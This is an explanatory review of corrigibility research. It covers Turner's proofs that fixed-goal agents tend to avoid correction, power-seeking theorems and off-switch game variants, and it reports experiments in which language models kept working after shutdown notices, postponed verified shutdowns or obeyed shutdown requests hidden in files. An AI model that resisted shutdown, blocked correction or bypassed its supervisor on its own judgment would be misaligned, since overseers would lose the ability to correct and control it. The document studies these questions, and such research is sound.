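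In tailcalled's other example, the AI locks a human in a box with a computer that gives full control over the AI's policy, but the computer needs a password. She could physically type the right password, so the AI scores highly even if she doesn't know it. Turner's definition is meant to exclude such cases by restricting her to policies that she can think of. But tailcalled doubts that anyone can easily say which policies those are. The objection seems fair, since she could think of typing any particular string without knowing which one is correct.

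Turner replied that he was not proposing a way to make AI corrigible, and he edited the post to make this clearer. He calls the quantity "a measurement I find interesting", which captures only part of what corrigibility means. His post had already warned that it would be unsafe for a smart AI to optimise the quantity, and noted that an AI would score highly even if it killed the human just before adopting the policy she had asked for. This answers the objection about optimisation but not the ranking problem, because someone who used the quantity only to compare two channels would still get the wrong answer at the hub.

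Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove similar results for empowerment. Empowerment is always at least as great as goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. Individual power is based on how likely the person would be to attain each of her possible goals if she pursued it, and high individual power guarantees a certain amount of goal revelation.

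The guarantees do not hold in the other direction. An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment may give her a great deal of control over things irrelevant to all her goals, when it could have let her attain every one of them. Goal revelation can also be high when she attains none of her goals. If a robot goes to B whenever its supervisor wants A, and to A whenever she wants B, an observer can tell exactly what she wants, but she never gets it. Turner mentions the same possibility for his own measure. This reversal is the less serious problem, because a supervisor who notices it can ask for the opposite room, while no request will make irrelevant options useful.

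To calculate individual power, one raises the probability of attaining each goal to an exponent ζ, adds the results and takes the logarithm to base 2. A ζ above 1 favours reliable over uncertain success. At the hub, with ζ = 2, the reliable channel gives log₂(1² + 1²) = 1, and the channel that works half the time gives log₂(0.5² + 0.5²) = −1. This ranking agrees with the limits on regret.

The measures also differ outside contrived examples. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated random one-step environments and found that the three measures were correlated but agreed on which state was best only about half the time. They do not claim that any of the three would be safe for an AI to maximise, and they warn that an AI rewarded for what people can attain might manipulate which goals count.

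## Why an agent with a wrong goal tends to avoid correction

A robot with the wrong goal is no more likely to have a flat battery than one with the right goal, but a robot's goal can determine whether it jams its own radio. The robots the supervisor most needs to correct may also lose the most from correction, at least if they are fixed-goal agents, which treat a correction as a change imposed on them.

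### Ten steps and one chance to refuse

Turner, writing online as TurnTrout, analysed a model small enough to list every outcome in *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*. It has three states, laid out like the hub with open doors. In those terms, the robot starts at the hub and acts for ten steps, and its reward depends only on where it ends up. On its first step, it can disable the correction channel and then move freely until the episode ends. If it does anything else on that step, the supervisor corrects it, and it then follows a policy that takes it to room B. The robot knows all this when it plans.

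Turner calls the robot weakly corrigible to the new policy if at least one of its optimal policies leaves the channel alone, and strictly corrigible if all of them do.

The episode can end in four ways: the robot is corrected and ends in room B, or it is not corrected and ends in room A, at the hub or in room B. Suppose the reward can depend on both the robot's location and whether the supervisor corrected it, and the four endings are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Allowing the correction is strictly best for the robot only if the corrected ending is worth 4, which is true in 6 of the 24 possible orders. For any other four rewards, the share of orders in which allowing the correction is strictly best is also a quarter, or zero if two endings tie for best. With n places instead of three, the share is at most 1/(n + 1), which is 9% for ten places and 1% for 99.

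If the reward depends only on the robot's location, room B is worth the same with or without a correction. As long as the three rewards differ, room B has the highest reward in a third of their permutations. Even in those cases, the robot is only weakly corrigible, because it could get the same reward by disabling the channel and walking to room B.

If a robot strictly prefers to let the supervisor send it to room B, that ending was already the best one by its own reward, so the robots that accept this correction are the ones that need it least. Turner remarks that such a correction adds no new information unless several endings tie for best, and he finds it unnatural to balance the rewards exactly enough to create a tie.

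### A robot the supervisor could send anywhere

Perfect corrigibility requires more than being willing to go to room B, because the supervisor must be able to install any policy. Suppose she might send the robot to room A, to the hub or to room B, and that the reward R depends only on the place. For the robot to be strictly corrigible to the policy that leads to room B, the reward there has to exceed everything it could get by disabling the channel:

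R(B) > max{R(A), R(hub), R(B)}

This is impossible, because R(B) cannot be greater than itself. Weak corrigibility replaces > with ≥, so room B only has to be among the best places. But for the robot to be weakly corrigible to all three policies, room A and the hub must also be among the best, so all three rewards must be equal. A robot with a constant reward accepts any correction but has no reason to do anything else.

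The result changes if the reward can depend on whether the supervisor corrected the robot. If every corrected ending is worth 2 and every uncorrected ending is worth 1, the robot is strictly corrigible to all three policies. But when the supervisor is satisfied and will correct the robot only if it does something to prompt her, the robot tries to prompt a correction she had no reason to make, because a corrected ending is still worth twice as much.

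Turner traces both problems to the fact that a reward on final states ranks the endings the same way in every situation. The supervisor wants the robot to prefer the corrected ending when she intends to correct it and not otherwise, which is impossible with a single fixed ranking. The "VNM" in his title stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern, who showed that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of one utility function.

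A commenter on the post also described a robot in a hallway, with a switch that tells it whether to go to the left end or the right end. Its supervisor sets the switch to "right", then to "left", then back to "right", so the robot passes the same spot several times. If a single utility function of its position guided the robot, every move would have to take it somewhere better, so it could never return to where it had been. The commenters concluded that such an agent could still obey the switch if each correction replaced its utility function.

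It is unclear how far the impossibility extends. Turner said he put "Can Be" in the title because he had proved the result only for this model, which has a single reward at the end. Another commenter objected that the proof fails if the reward can depend on the whole sequence of events. Turner agreed that such a reward can mostly solve the ten-step problem by penalizing the robot for disabling the channel. He called this "hacky" because it rules out the unwanted policies directly. This is easy here because the robot has only one way to refuse correction, but a designer would have to anticipate every way a real robot could refuse.

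### Swapping rewards

The fractions in the ten-step model come from a more general theory, which Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) published as *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* before it appeared in chapter 4 of Turner's dissertation. The main idea is that the more ways an agent has to finish, the more possible goals there are for which one of those ways is best.

Suppose a robot is at a fork. The left road leads to one room and the right road leads to two, and the robot can stay forever in whichever room it enters. If a reward function makes the left room strictly best, swapping that room's reward with the reward of one of the rooms on the right makes the right road strictly better. This swap pairs each reward function that favours left with a different one that favours right, so the functions that favour left can't outnumber those that favour right.

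Turner's general version compares two actions, a and a′, in a finite Markov decision process. The futures open to the agent after a must contain a copy of those open after a′, meaning that swapping some pairs of states turns the futures after a′ into part of the set after a. Each set of futures must also be reachable only through the corresponding action. If both conditions hold, then for every discount factor, at least as many permutations of any reward function make only a optimal as make only a′ optimal (Proposition 4.25). If, after taking a′, the agent also can't return to the state where it chose between the actions, then for most ways of distributing rewards over states, a leads to at least as much POWER, which measures how well the agent could pursue a range of goals.

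Exact copies are rare outside small examples. The conditions are easier to meet at γ = 1, where only the long-run average reward counts, because the comparison involves only the states and cycles in which the agent could stay indefinitely (Theorem 4.29). A corollary applies to any single state where the agent could stay forever. If there are at least two other such states, most permutations make it optimal to end up somewhere else.

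In such models, shutdown is usually a state the agent cannot leave, so an agent that does best to end up elsewhere must avoid it. Turner's example is Pac-Man, in which the game ends when a ghost catches the player. He treats the "game over" screen as one state that repeats forever. A player who survives can reach thousands of other endings, so most reward functions favour survival, even though few of those functions resemble the game's real scoring.

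The theorem does not imply that an agent will always seek POWER. Turner constructs an environment in which gaining POWER is a detour for most reward functions. This is possible because POWER is an average over goals, so a state that is extremely useful for a few goals can have high POWER without being worth visiting for most of them. He also notes that irregular randomness in an environment can break the symmetry the proof relies on.

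He also speculates, more informally, that most goals would favour acquiring nearly all available resources, because an agent with a million dollars and two years can reach far more final states than one with a thousand dollars and two months. This claim is much less secure than the result on shutdown, since he does not show that anything as complicated as an economy has the symmetries the theorems require.

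### Agents that do not find the best policy

Real agents rarely find optimal policies, so in chapter 5 Turner replaces optimality with a weaker property, retargetability. He introduces it with playing cards. Box A contains a diamond, and box B contains a heart and a spade. An agent gives the cards utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order and takes the one with the highest utility. The agent takes a card from box B in four of the six possible orders.

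More generally, a decision rule takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The rule is retargetable from A to B if some rearrangement of the parameter turns every preference for A into a preference for B. If n such rearrangements exist and always give different results, then at least n times as many versions of each parameter favour B over A as favour A over B (Theorem 5.6).

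This covers an agent that picks cards at random, since it is more likely to choose box B whatever its parameter. It also covers a simple learning program that tries different actions, estimates their rewards and takes the action with the highest estimate. It doesn't cover a program that always takes the diamond.

Turner applies the theorem to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores rooms and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. If the reward can depend in any way on what the agent sees at the end, an overwhelming number of reward functions favour leaving the first room. Designers usually write simpler reward functions, so Turner also considers one that only assigns a value to each of the four kinds of item. If the agent plans perfectly, at least three times as many permutations of the four values favour leaving the first room as favour staying.

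The result also depends on how well an algorithm explores. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so no choice of item values can make it go elsewhere. If a better algorithm can find a sword in another room, swapping the values of the key and the sword turns an agent that stays into one that leaves. Turner concludes that agents become more retargetable as training methods improve. In 2022 he thought the only reason agents did not resist their designers in practice was that they could not yet learn such complicated sequences of actions.

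### What blocking is worth

An agent that keeps its options open is useful to the supervisor as long as correction is guaranteed. In the delayed specification games, the agent eventually uses those options to pursue the true reward. A fixed-goal agent keeps its options open to pursue its present reward, and a correction takes those options away.

Suppose the three places at the hub have independent random rewards between 0 and 1, and γ is close to 1. A robot that can move freely will earn about 0.75 per step on average, because it can go to the best of the three. If the supervisor sends it to a place chosen without regard to its present reward, it will average only 0.5 per step by that reward. The robot therefore has a reason to prevent her from intervening, even though she may be sending it where it ought to go.

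Even a small chance of correction can make blocking worthwhile. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the robot is in room A, where its proxy reward is 1 per step. Staying there after this step is worth a further 99 in discounted reward. If there is a 2% chance that the supervisor then sends it somewhere the proxy reward is always zero, its expected loss is 0.02 × 99 = 1.98. Blocking the channel takes one step, during which the robot earns nothing, so it gives up a reward of 1 to avoid that larger loss.

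The incentive to block correction is much stronger if the risk recurs. With a 2% chance of correction after every step, staying in room A without blocking is worth about 34, while blocking first and staying is worth 99. The robot would gain by blocking even if the chance were only slightly above 1 in 10,000 per step.

Patience has opposite effects on the supervisor's guarantee and the robot's cooperation:

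| Discount factor | Turner's limit on proportional regret, t + k = 2 | One-time chance of correction above which blocking pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 11% |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.1% |

As γ approaches 1, Turner's bound becomes tighter. But the robot also stands to lose proxy reward further into the future, so it gains more by preventing the correction that the bound depends on.

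The doors have a similar effect. Once a robot has locked itself in room A, a correction cannot get it out, so it has no reason to jam its radio. If the doors are open, the supervisor can call it back, and jamming the radio protects nearly all the value it can get under its proxy. A fixed-goal robot therefore has the most to gain from preventing correction in reversible environments, which are also where perfect correction is most useful to the supervisor.

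None of this makes Turner's regret bounds false, but they don't apply to a first policy that prevents the switch to an optimal one.

### When failures fall on the wrong goals

In the earlier calculations, a correction worked with probability q whatever the robot's goal was. A supervisor who sends corrections to many robots and uses the fraction that comply as an estimate of q can be seriously misled.

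Suppose 20% of robots have wrong goals, with a proportional regret of 1 if they stay uncorrected and 0 if the supervisor corrects them. The other 80% have the right goal and no regret. If every correction has a 20% chance of failing, whatever the robot's goal, the average regret is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If instead all the robots with wrong goals resist and no others do, 80% of corrections still succeed, but the average regret is 0.20, the same as without a correction channel.

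| Share of robots with wrong goals | Who resists | Corrections accepted | Average regret | Regret predicted if failures were independent of goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Half of those with wrong goals | 90% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 20% | All of those with wrong goals | 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1% | All of those with wrong goals | 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

In the last row, the real regret is 100 times the prediction, even though the acceptance rate is 99%. If only robots with wrong goals resist, assuming independence underestimates the regret by a factor of 1 divided by the share of robots with wrong goals, so this factor is largest when wrong goals are rare.

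The q in the regret bounds should be the probability that a correction works on an agent that needs it. To estimate q, a supervisor would have to ask robots to do something that conflicts with their current goal, preferably in a setting where a refusal does no damage. She cannot estimate it by sending them to rooms they were about to enter anyway.

The example is a worst case, because a wrong proxy may still produce the right behaviour, and a robot with a harmful goal may be unable to block the channel or may not realise that it can. How reliably wrong goals lead to failures in practice is an empirical question that the theorems about permutations don't settle.

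### Does a trained agent maximise its reward?

The theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal, an assumption Turner himself later criticised. He argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning generally do not come to value the reward signal. A robot rewarded for picking up litter may develop habits or goals related to litter without searching for the policy with the highest total reward.

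He also added a warning to his post on the ten-step model. He still considers the post's narrow technical claims correct, but practically irrelevant to making AI systems safe, because real policies are not optimal and reward functions are not goals. In the published version of the chapter on retargetability, Turner and Tadepalli likewise stress that trained agents need not be close to optimal for their reward.

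This caveat has limited force, because a system may learn a goal from training that isn't its reward function. If it plans for that goal, it has the same reason to avoid a correction that conflicts with it. But the counting argument then has to be about the goals that training produces, and there is little reason to expect these to be spread evenly over all permutations of some reward function.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár tried to fill this gap in 2023 with a theorem that Thorstad examines in detail. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in the states it visited during training. In a new situation, one action shuts the agent down and others lead to states it has never visited, whose rewards training did not constrain. Suppose a reward function favours shutdown, and swap its reward for being shut down with its reward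 for another state that the agent can keep returning to. The new function fits the training equally well but, if γ is high enough, makes shutdown a mistake. With many such states, nearly all the reward functions that fit the training favour staying on.

Thorstad objects to the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely. If you found somebody's pet albino snake unattended, you could steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children, but these extra options would hardly make you less likely to walk away. You would have learned from other situations how to treat other people's property. Thorstad thinks current AI systems also learn general features of situations, so one that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino snake.

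This objection to the theorem seems right, but it doesn't show that trained systems will accept correction. A system might generalise from its training to honouring shutdown requests, or to finishing its work despite interruptions. Thorstad accepts that training with more shutdown requests could improve safety.

Gallow, a philosopher discussed in *The Veto Variable*, makes a different criticism of arguments from random goals. He finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires is somewhat biased towards keeping those desires and having more choices later, but he concludes that we should think it no more likely than not that the agent will make choices that promote its survival. *The Veto Variable* replies that its own argument does not rely on random goals. If a particular goal takes time to achieve, an agent that is shut down before then is less likely to achieve it. The paper concedes that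 this shows only the direction of the incentive, and that predicting behaviour also requires knowing its strength.

Elliott Thornley proved a theorem in 2024 that also does not rely on counting goals. In Thorstad's account, an agent can prevent someone from pressing a shutdown button, press it itself or leave it alone. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen without a press, it will reliably prevent one, and if it prefers what it expects after a press, it will reliably cause one. The proof assumes that the agent plans ahead, has consistent preferences and cares about tampering with the button only insofar as tampering affects what happens next.

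Thorstad replies that this leaves out the request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but once told to drop it, the dog would rather obey. Similarly, an agent that respects human preferences can prefer obeying a request to overriding it, even if everything that follows is identical. Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train agents to be averse to tampering with a button. Thorstad thinks this difficulty matters only if the agent is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. A robot whose only goal is a wrong proxy would not respect human preferences unless someone had trained it to. The dispute is therefore largely about what a trained system learns besides its task.

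### Thirteen language models and a shutdown notice

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested shutdown behaviour in a 2026 study that Thorstad treats as the most comprehensive so far. They asked thirteen leading language models to solve a series of mathematics problems, requesting each new problem after finishing the last. Partway through, they told the models that the next request would trigger a script to shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still went on to answer more problems.

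The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. The researchers then tried adding instructions to accept shutdown:

| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown requests | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if this interferes with the current task | – | – | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

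Schlatter and colleagues concluded that resistance can arise, and can be hard to eliminate, in some leading systems and some situations.

Thorstad is more cautious. He finds the initial resistance unsurprising, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and had given them no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He also notes that this is a single study of a single harmless task, and that a substantial problem remained in only one of the thirteen models once the instructions were clear. He thinks most of the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

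A follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team supports his reading. Three leading models stopped resisting shutdown when the team explained how they should let it happen. They also stopped when the team told them they were being shut down because their operators would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. An agent that wanted above all to survive would have had more reason to resist after hearing this. The results fit better with models that saw the shutdown as an obstacle to an assigned task, although an agent whose goal was to get the problems solved might also welcome a more capable successor.

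For a supervisor, a misunderstanding can be as bad as a conflict of goals, because if a model continues after misreading her instructions, the correction has still failed. Unlike a conflict of goals, though, a misunderstanding can be fixed with better wording, and there is no particular reason for misunderstandings to be more common among models with harmful goals.

### Requests to stop in the middle of a job

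Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more varied test in *ShutdownMod*. They took records of AI agents at work, cut each one off at some point, and inserted a shutdown request. A model then had to continue as if it were the agent. It could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or first check a digital signature that showed whether the request came from the authorised operator. Biyani and colleagues counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or carried on with the task.

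They tested seven models on 150 jobs: 50 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 jobs from SWE-chat's real conversations between developers and coding agents. With six shutdown messages and ten insertion points per job, this made 63,000 tests. Overall, 0.8% of responses were non-compliant on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

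Failure rates varied widely between models. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 11.7% of the time on Terminal-Bench but only 0.9% on SWE-bench. Four of the seven models never exceeded 1.1% on either benchmark and always complied on SWE-chat. The wording of the request also mattered. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop, while all models together failed to comply only 0.3% of the time when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task.

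Some models continued even after confirming that the request was genuine. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after a successful signature check, compared with 25.1% on SWE-bench and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench. Kimi K3 once verified a scheduled shutdown but postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. These figures may slightly overstate resistance, since in 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

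The reasons models gave for not complying varied with the setting. On Terminal-Bench, models called the request suspicious in 38.6% of non-compliant responses and put the task first in 22%. On SWE-bench, they gave no reason in about half and said the work was nearly finished in another 14.4%. When a budget warning included an instruction to stop, a model sometimes took the warning as a reason to work faster. Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons do not establish a model's underlying motivation.

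On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of a job to 1.2% near the end. An agent that gains only by finishing would likely behave this way, because it has more to lose by stopping when it is close to success. But on Terminal-Bench, non-compliance peaked at 4.5% around the middle and was 1.9% at the end. Qwen's rate there fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because it came to treat the requests as less suspicious. No single account of the models' goals explains both patterns.

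Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without a signature check, using 300 requests per model on each. In a further test, they hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read while working. Here a model should not stop, because the request doesn't come from its operator. The results on Terminal-Bench were:

| Model | Non-compliance with a signature check | Non-compliance without one | Hidden requests obeyed, out of 32 |
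|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Fable 5 complied with every request when it could check the signature, ignored 23% of requests when it could not, and obeyed only one of the hidden requests. The 23% does not reliably measure how much it resists its operator, because it could not tell who was asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always stopped when asked, but it also obeyed 26 of the 32 hidden requests. If anyone can use the channel through which a supervisor controls a perfectly corrigible agent, then anyone can control the agent.

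These experiments also test only whether a model stops, which is much less than Turner's definition requires. In the two benchmark settings, the models only proposed commands that nobody carried out, so a refusal did not stop the researchers from ending the session. An operator who can switch off the machine from outside doesn't need the model's consent, at least until the model can act on the machine that runs it or copy itself elsewhere.

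Both studies gave the models ordinary jobs. Neither compared models with acceptable goals to models with harmful ones, so the rates do not show how often a correction would succeed on a system that needed it. If 1% of systems had a harmful goal and refused every request, they could easily go unnoticed in an average non-compliance rate of 1% to 4%.

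## Deference that rests on uncertainty about the goal

A robot that is uncertain about its goal might welcome a correction that a robot with a fixed goal would try to block. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. They try to derive the robot's acceptance of correction from what it wants and what it doesn't know, rather than assuming it.

### Acting, asking or switching off

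The game has one human and one robot, which is considering a single action. The action is worth U to the human. She knows U, at least well enough to act on it, while the robot has only probabilities for it. Both want U to be as high as possible. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch. The result is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
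- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

A rational human lets the robot go ahead if U is positive and switches it off if U is negative. Waiting therefore always yields the larger of U and 0, and the robot values it at E[max(U, 0)]. Acting is worth E[U]. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U and never smaller than 0, its average can't be smaller than the average of either:

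E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring is strictly better than both alternatives if the robot thinks that U could be positive and could be negative.

Suppose the action is worth +2 with probability 0.7 and −3 with probability 0.3. Acting has an expected value of 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5. If the robot waits, the human blocks the action in the bad case, so the expected value is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. The gain of 0.9 is the expected loss that the human prevents.

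The robot has a reason to defer only because the human's choice depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off at random, waiting would be worth 0.5 times the probability that the lightning missed, and the robot would do better to act before the storm. A robot that models the human's choice as independent of U likewise has no reason to defer to her.

An off switch gives the supervisor only one alternative policy, but the argument extends to perfect corrigibility. If she knows the true reward and can install whichever policy is best for it, deferring is worth the average, over the possible rewards, of the best value achievable under each. No single policy the robot could choose for itself has a higher average value. This is why the robot at the hub with locking doors did better by waiting a step for instructions than by entering the more likely room at once.

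The incentive to defer grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks as the action looks more clearly good or bad. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, deferring is worth 0.08 more than acting. If the standard deviation is 2 instead, the advantage is 0.40. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the advantage is less than 0.01.

### When the supervisor makes mistakes

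Suppose the supervisor makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. In the example, deferring is now worth

(1 − e) × 1.4 − e × 0.9 = 1.4 − 2.3e

This is more than the 0.5 from acting only while e is below about 39%. A robot that is more confident tolerates far fewer mistakes:

| Robot's probability that the action is worth +2 | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect supervisor | Error rate below which it defers |
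|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.5 | 1.4 | 39% |
| 90% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 99% | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1.5% |
| 99.9% | 1.995 | 1.998 | 0.15% |
| 100% | 2 | 2 | none |

A robot that is certain of U is indifferent between acting and asking a perfect supervisor, and any chance that the supervisor will make a mistake makes it act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. Because the car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler does not, offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

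Real supervisors probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To model this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the human approve the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the usual mathematical constant and a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1, she approves an action worth +2 about 88% of the time and one worth −3 about 5% of the time. For the robot that is 70% sure the action is worth +2, the expected value of deferring is then 1.19, still far above the 0.5 it expects from acting without her approval.

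If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two moves is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human approves the action, π′ is its slope, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the robot's gain from her being more likely to approve better actions, and the second is the loss it would take if she overruled it at random. If her probability of approving doesn't rise with U on average, the robot should never defer.

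Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. The robot becomes less useful because it still has to decide what to propose. If it ignored what it knew about which of ten rooms its supervisor wants, it would propose the right one a tenth of the time, and she would have to refuse its other proposals.

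### Following orders and serving preferences

A robot also has a reason to depart from its supervisor's orders when she is not perfectly rational. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that the robot can then always do better by inferring her preferences and acting on them than by following her literal orders.

For example, suppose a supervisor tells a robot three times which room she wants, and each time she has an independent 20% chance of naming the wrong one. A robot that obeys her last order goes to the right room 80% of the time, while one that goes to the room she named most often is right 89.6% of the time. The second robot disobeys her last order in 16% of cases, and in four-fifths of those cases she is better off because it disobeyed.

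The second robot depends on its model of her mistakes. Suppose she asked for room A twice and meant it, then learned that room A had flooded and asked for room B. A robot that assumes her wishes never change is 80% sure her third order was a slip, so it goes to room A. The obedient robot goes to room B without needing to understand anything about her.

Milli and colleagues also study how performance suffers when the robot is wrong about which features of the world a person cares about, or about how rational she is. They find that some inference methods make the robot more obedient than others do, and they suggest that robots should decide intelligently when to obey but err on the side of obedience. This advice seems sensible, but it gives up the original appeal of the off-switch game, in which the robot's uncertainty was supposed to produce the right amount of deference without designers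 adding a bias towards obedience.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and lets each side see only part of the situation. The human is still perfectly rational, and the robot still wants exactly what she wants.

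In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained a piece of code that is equally likely to be written for the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these values:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
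|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. On version 1.0, the person expects an average of −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, she expects +2, so she agrees. The expected value over all four cases is 1.

The assistant can do better by running legacy code right away and asking only about modern code. Legacy code is worth +1 on average, because it works well on the old system and fails harmlessly on the new one. Modern code can crash the old system, so the assistant needs the person's knowledge before running it. This policy raises the expected value to 7/4, and Garber and colleagues report that it is the only optimal way for the two to play. An assistant with no goal of its own therefore acts without consulting a rational person half the time, because doing so benefits her.

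The original result also holds in a more general form. If the assistant's observations add nothing to what the person already knows, there is a best way to play in which the assistant always defers. If the person's observations add nothing to what the assistant already knows, there is a best way to play in which the assistant never defers. Neither case requires the person or the assistant to know everything.

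Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant may defer less when the person knows more, and that taking information away from the assistant can also make it defer less. The file example shows how the first effect can arise. If the person didn't know which version she was running, approving every request would be worth 0.5, which is the best the pair could do. The assistant could then ask every time, though her approval would give it no information. Once she knows her version, she refuses some requests, and some of those refusals are mistakes because she can't see the code. The assistant then does better to stop asking about legacy code.

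If the assistant could tell her which kind of code it had, she could make every decision correctly, for an expected value of 2. However, Garber and colleagues prove that limited communication can reduce deference. Nayebi bases his design for corrigible agents on a version of this game.

These results make it harder to interpret an agent's behaviour. When an agent bypasses its supervisor, it may have a bad goal, or it may have a good goal and private information. The supervisor can't tell which from the act alone, because she lacks the information that would justify it.

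### More than one round, and questions that cost something

The original game ends after one decision, and asking carries no penalty. Freedman and Gleave relaxed both assumptions in 2022, and Garber and colleagues credit them with showing that the main results require feedback to be available without penalty.

In longer games, deference can fail because switching off also ends every later opportunity. Suppose the robot at the hub proposes to enter room A, its supervisor wants room B, and there are 50 steps left. If she can answer only "go ahead" or "switch off", she has to choose "switch off" to keep it out of A. The robot learns from this that A is wrong and B is probably right. It could now earn nearly 50 for her by staying on and going to B, so a robot that maximises her reward will ignore the switch. A third answer, "not that, but stay on", would fix this case. If she still chose "switch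 off", the robot could conclude that she wanted it off.

The time lost by asking matters most when the robot is confident. In the example with values of +2 and −3, asking a perfect supervisor is worth 0.9 to a robot that is 70% sure the action is good, but only 0.03 to one that is 99% sure. If each question takes up 0.05 worth of her time, the first robot asks and the second doesn't. Over 1,000 such decisions, the second robot expects to make ten mistakes and lose 30 in total, which is less than the 50 lost by asking every time. She may well prefer this robot to one that checks with her before every move, but she can no longer count on being able to stop it before it acts.

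Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, prove that when asking a question lowers the robot's payoff, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. They advise a person who wants to keep her off switch not to penalise the robot for sending messages. She would still have to spend time answering them, but the robot would no longer take that into account.

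### Best guesses and forced choices

The same work studies how a robot's learning method affects its willingness to defer. A person first tells the robot which options she prefers to others. The robot estimates her utility function from these comparisons and then acts, does nothing or defers. Her judgement is slightly noisy, so she sometimes picks the worse of two similar options.

Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly generated utility function and 30 noisy comparisons. They compared a robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's utility with three that also tracked their uncertainty, using approximations of different quality. The robot with the single estimate never deferred. It treated that estimate as correct, so by its calculation, letting the human decide could only add a risk of error. The other three robots behaved similarly, so a crude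 measure of uncertainty worked nearly as well as an accurate one.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should not use models that make only point predictions, such as an ordinary neural network, because such a system might disable its own off switch. This goes somewhat beyond their result, because they interpret any decision not to defer as disabling the switch. A program that acts on its best guess without asking would not necessarily resist being switched off. Their result does show that such a program calculates no benefit from its operator's oversight.

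People may also seem less rational than they are because of how researchers collect their preferences. Researchers usually show someone two options and make her choose one. But if she cares about two things she can't easily weigh against each other, such as speed and safety, neither option may be better for her overall. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* models a person who settles such cases with weights that vary a little from one choice to the next.

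Suppose a person is choosing between two routes, one 6 points better for speed and the other 6 points better for safety. If her weight on speed averages 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.05, she picks the fast route about 66% of the time and the safe one about 34%. If one route were better on both counts, she would pick it every time. She is perfectly consistent when she can compare the options, but a robot that assumes she has a single utility function concludes that she often contradicts herself. If the robot also has no uncertainty about that function, it decides it knows better and stops deferring.

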